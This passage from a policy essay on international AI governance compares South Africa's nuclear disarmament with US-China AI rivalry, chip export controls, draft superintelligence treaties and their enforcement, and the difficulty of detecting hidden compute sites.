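Isolation may have helped to end South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. De Klerk called the weapons "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations", and he wanted to restore those relations. But he also called the weapons superfluous. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to leave Angola, and the Soviet threat was disappearing. Some historians suspect that the white government also did not want a future ANC government to inherit nuclear weapons. The American law of 1986 listed conditions about apartheid, and foreign governments could hardly demand the surrender of bombs they could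 not prove existed. The prospect of readmission had not persuaded the government to give up the weapons while it thought it needed them, but it probably made giving them up easier once the need had passed.

### Two powers that can hit back

The United States and China host most of the world's frontier developers, and neither could be isolated as thoroughly as South Africa was. Each can form its own group of partners. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a group to secure supplies of chips and minerals, with allies including Japan and South Korea. If either power lost its place in one organisation, or an international body refused to certify it, it could give more attention to a group it led.

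Both countries can also retaliate. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. On 9 October China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, announced wide controls on exports of these metals, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, and each side suspended its measures for a year. The dispute was about trade and technology, but a government that tried to punish China over AI safety would have to expect a similar response.

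China may soon be able to withhold AI as well. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt open-source releases. China's scientific associations had already shown at NeurIPS how fast a Chinese boycott could reverse a foreign decision.

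Terman's findings suggest that Washington would take criticism from its allies most seriously, but those allies have more to fear from Washington. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. Europe, Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for military protection, and Europe also needs American AI models and chips. They are in much the same position as Antigua, which won its trade case but did not collect.

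The United States and China have mostly chosen to negotiate. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

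A government can easily break an unwritten promise without losing face, because the two sides can remember it differently. The incident channel is more likely to work because it is easy to use, and hiding an accident would damage trust if the other government later discovered it. Cutting off diplomatic contact would also cut off this channel.

### Withholding chips and withholding standing

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These controls are a material sanction, though people sometimes call them isolation. They work by denying China a capability rather than by damaging its standing. A laboratory that cannot get enough chips trains smaller models or trains more slowly, regardless of its reputation.

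The chip controls also have no safety conditions. A Chinese developer cannot earn an exemption by testing its models or accepting an audit. When Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025, he asked for a quarter of the revenue in return. The controls could enforce safety norms only if the United States offered chips in exchange for safety measures and was willing to cut off sales again.

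The fuel embargo on South Africa shows the danger of denying supplies without such an offer, since it led the country to rely on a plant that also made weapons material. China is building its own chip industry, and in 2025 its regulators told companies to stop buying some chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Advanced chips are much harder to make than reactor fuel, so export controls can still slow Chinese developers. Distillation lets them partly get around the controls, because they can train their models on the outputs of models trained on chips they cannot buy. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

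In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose using chips to make dangerous training runs "logistically and technically infeasible" in every country. Manufacturers would build limits on computation into the hardware, a global registry would track each chip from the factory, and governments would restrict exports and production. If this worked, enforcement would not depend on governments caring about their reputations. The group concedes that some of the technology is not ready and that the political will may not exist.

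### How proposed treaties would punish a breach

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks) until it can be made safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition through an Executive Council. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ FLOP (individual calculations). Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many. Governments would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²² FLOP.

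A state that suspected a breach would first ask the other state to explain, which would answer within five days. If the answer did not settle the matter and the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. Except in emergencies, they would first try trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

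Diplomatic isolation plays almost no part in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. The closest measure is a visa ban, which is a step towards using force. They are sceptical about milder penalties partly because North Korea left the NPT and kept building nuclear weapons despite UN sanctions. A state that left their treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If it later worked towards superintelligence, the other members could still attack it. Scher and colleagues treat the threat of force as the core of the treaty, but threatening to bomb data centres in the United States or China would risk war between nuclear powers, so the threat is more believable against smaller states.

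Finke assumes the opposite, that the members cannot stop each other's AI work. He imagines the NATO countries and China agreeing to limit the computation used to train AI. They would be "bound by only minor material factors" and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that a good reputation would be especially valuable if countries with advanced AI still gained from trading with countries without it, which is uncertain.

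Guzman's and Brewster's work suggests that reputation may not be enough to isolate a state, and past treaties support their doubts. In December 2001 the United States announced that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and five months later Russia signed a new nuclear arms treaty with it. When the withdrawal took effect, Russia retaliated by abandoning an older agreement, but it did not treat American commitments as worthless.

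Finke's terms would at least keep the burden of complying low. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax them. If members could not then agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the limits for two years or end them. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave with four months' notice, roughly how long the fastest large AI data centre took to build. A state that can leave legally has less reason to cheat, but it also gives up less by joining.

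### Finding a hidden project

These penalties matter only if other states can detect the breach. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide the task into three parts: keeping monitored chips from being misused, tracking new chips, and finding hidden chips. They are fairly optimistic about the first two, because inspectors can watch a known data centre or switch it off, and only a few companies can make advanced AI chips.

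Hidden chips are the weak point. Public records link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unexplained after a thorough search. They measure a hidden site's size by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power. The table's last column roughly estimates how long each site would need to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming each chip averages 5 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second.

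| Size of site (H100 equivalents) | What outsiders could notice | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, and a steady 10-megawatt power load | About 2 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 3 weeks |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 months |

Satellites can usually find a site of 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding it. Smaller sites are much harder to detect, and if a government conceals a site, outsiders cannot rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many chips would need about four years to reach the limit on training compute, so the rule makes sense, but satellites could not enforce it. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies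 may be able to do better.

The draft treaty therefore relies on people as well as satellites. It would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could interview researchers and, after a credible tip, visit a suspected site. The host country would have to let them in within 24 hours. But a visit would need the consensus of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of itself, as each can already block action in the Security Council.

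Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own intelligence services too, and the treaty's technical body would have to share all its information with them. This might satisfy Washington and Beijing, but other governments would have to decide whether to believe one rival's accusation against the other when the accuser might be unwilling to publish its evidence.
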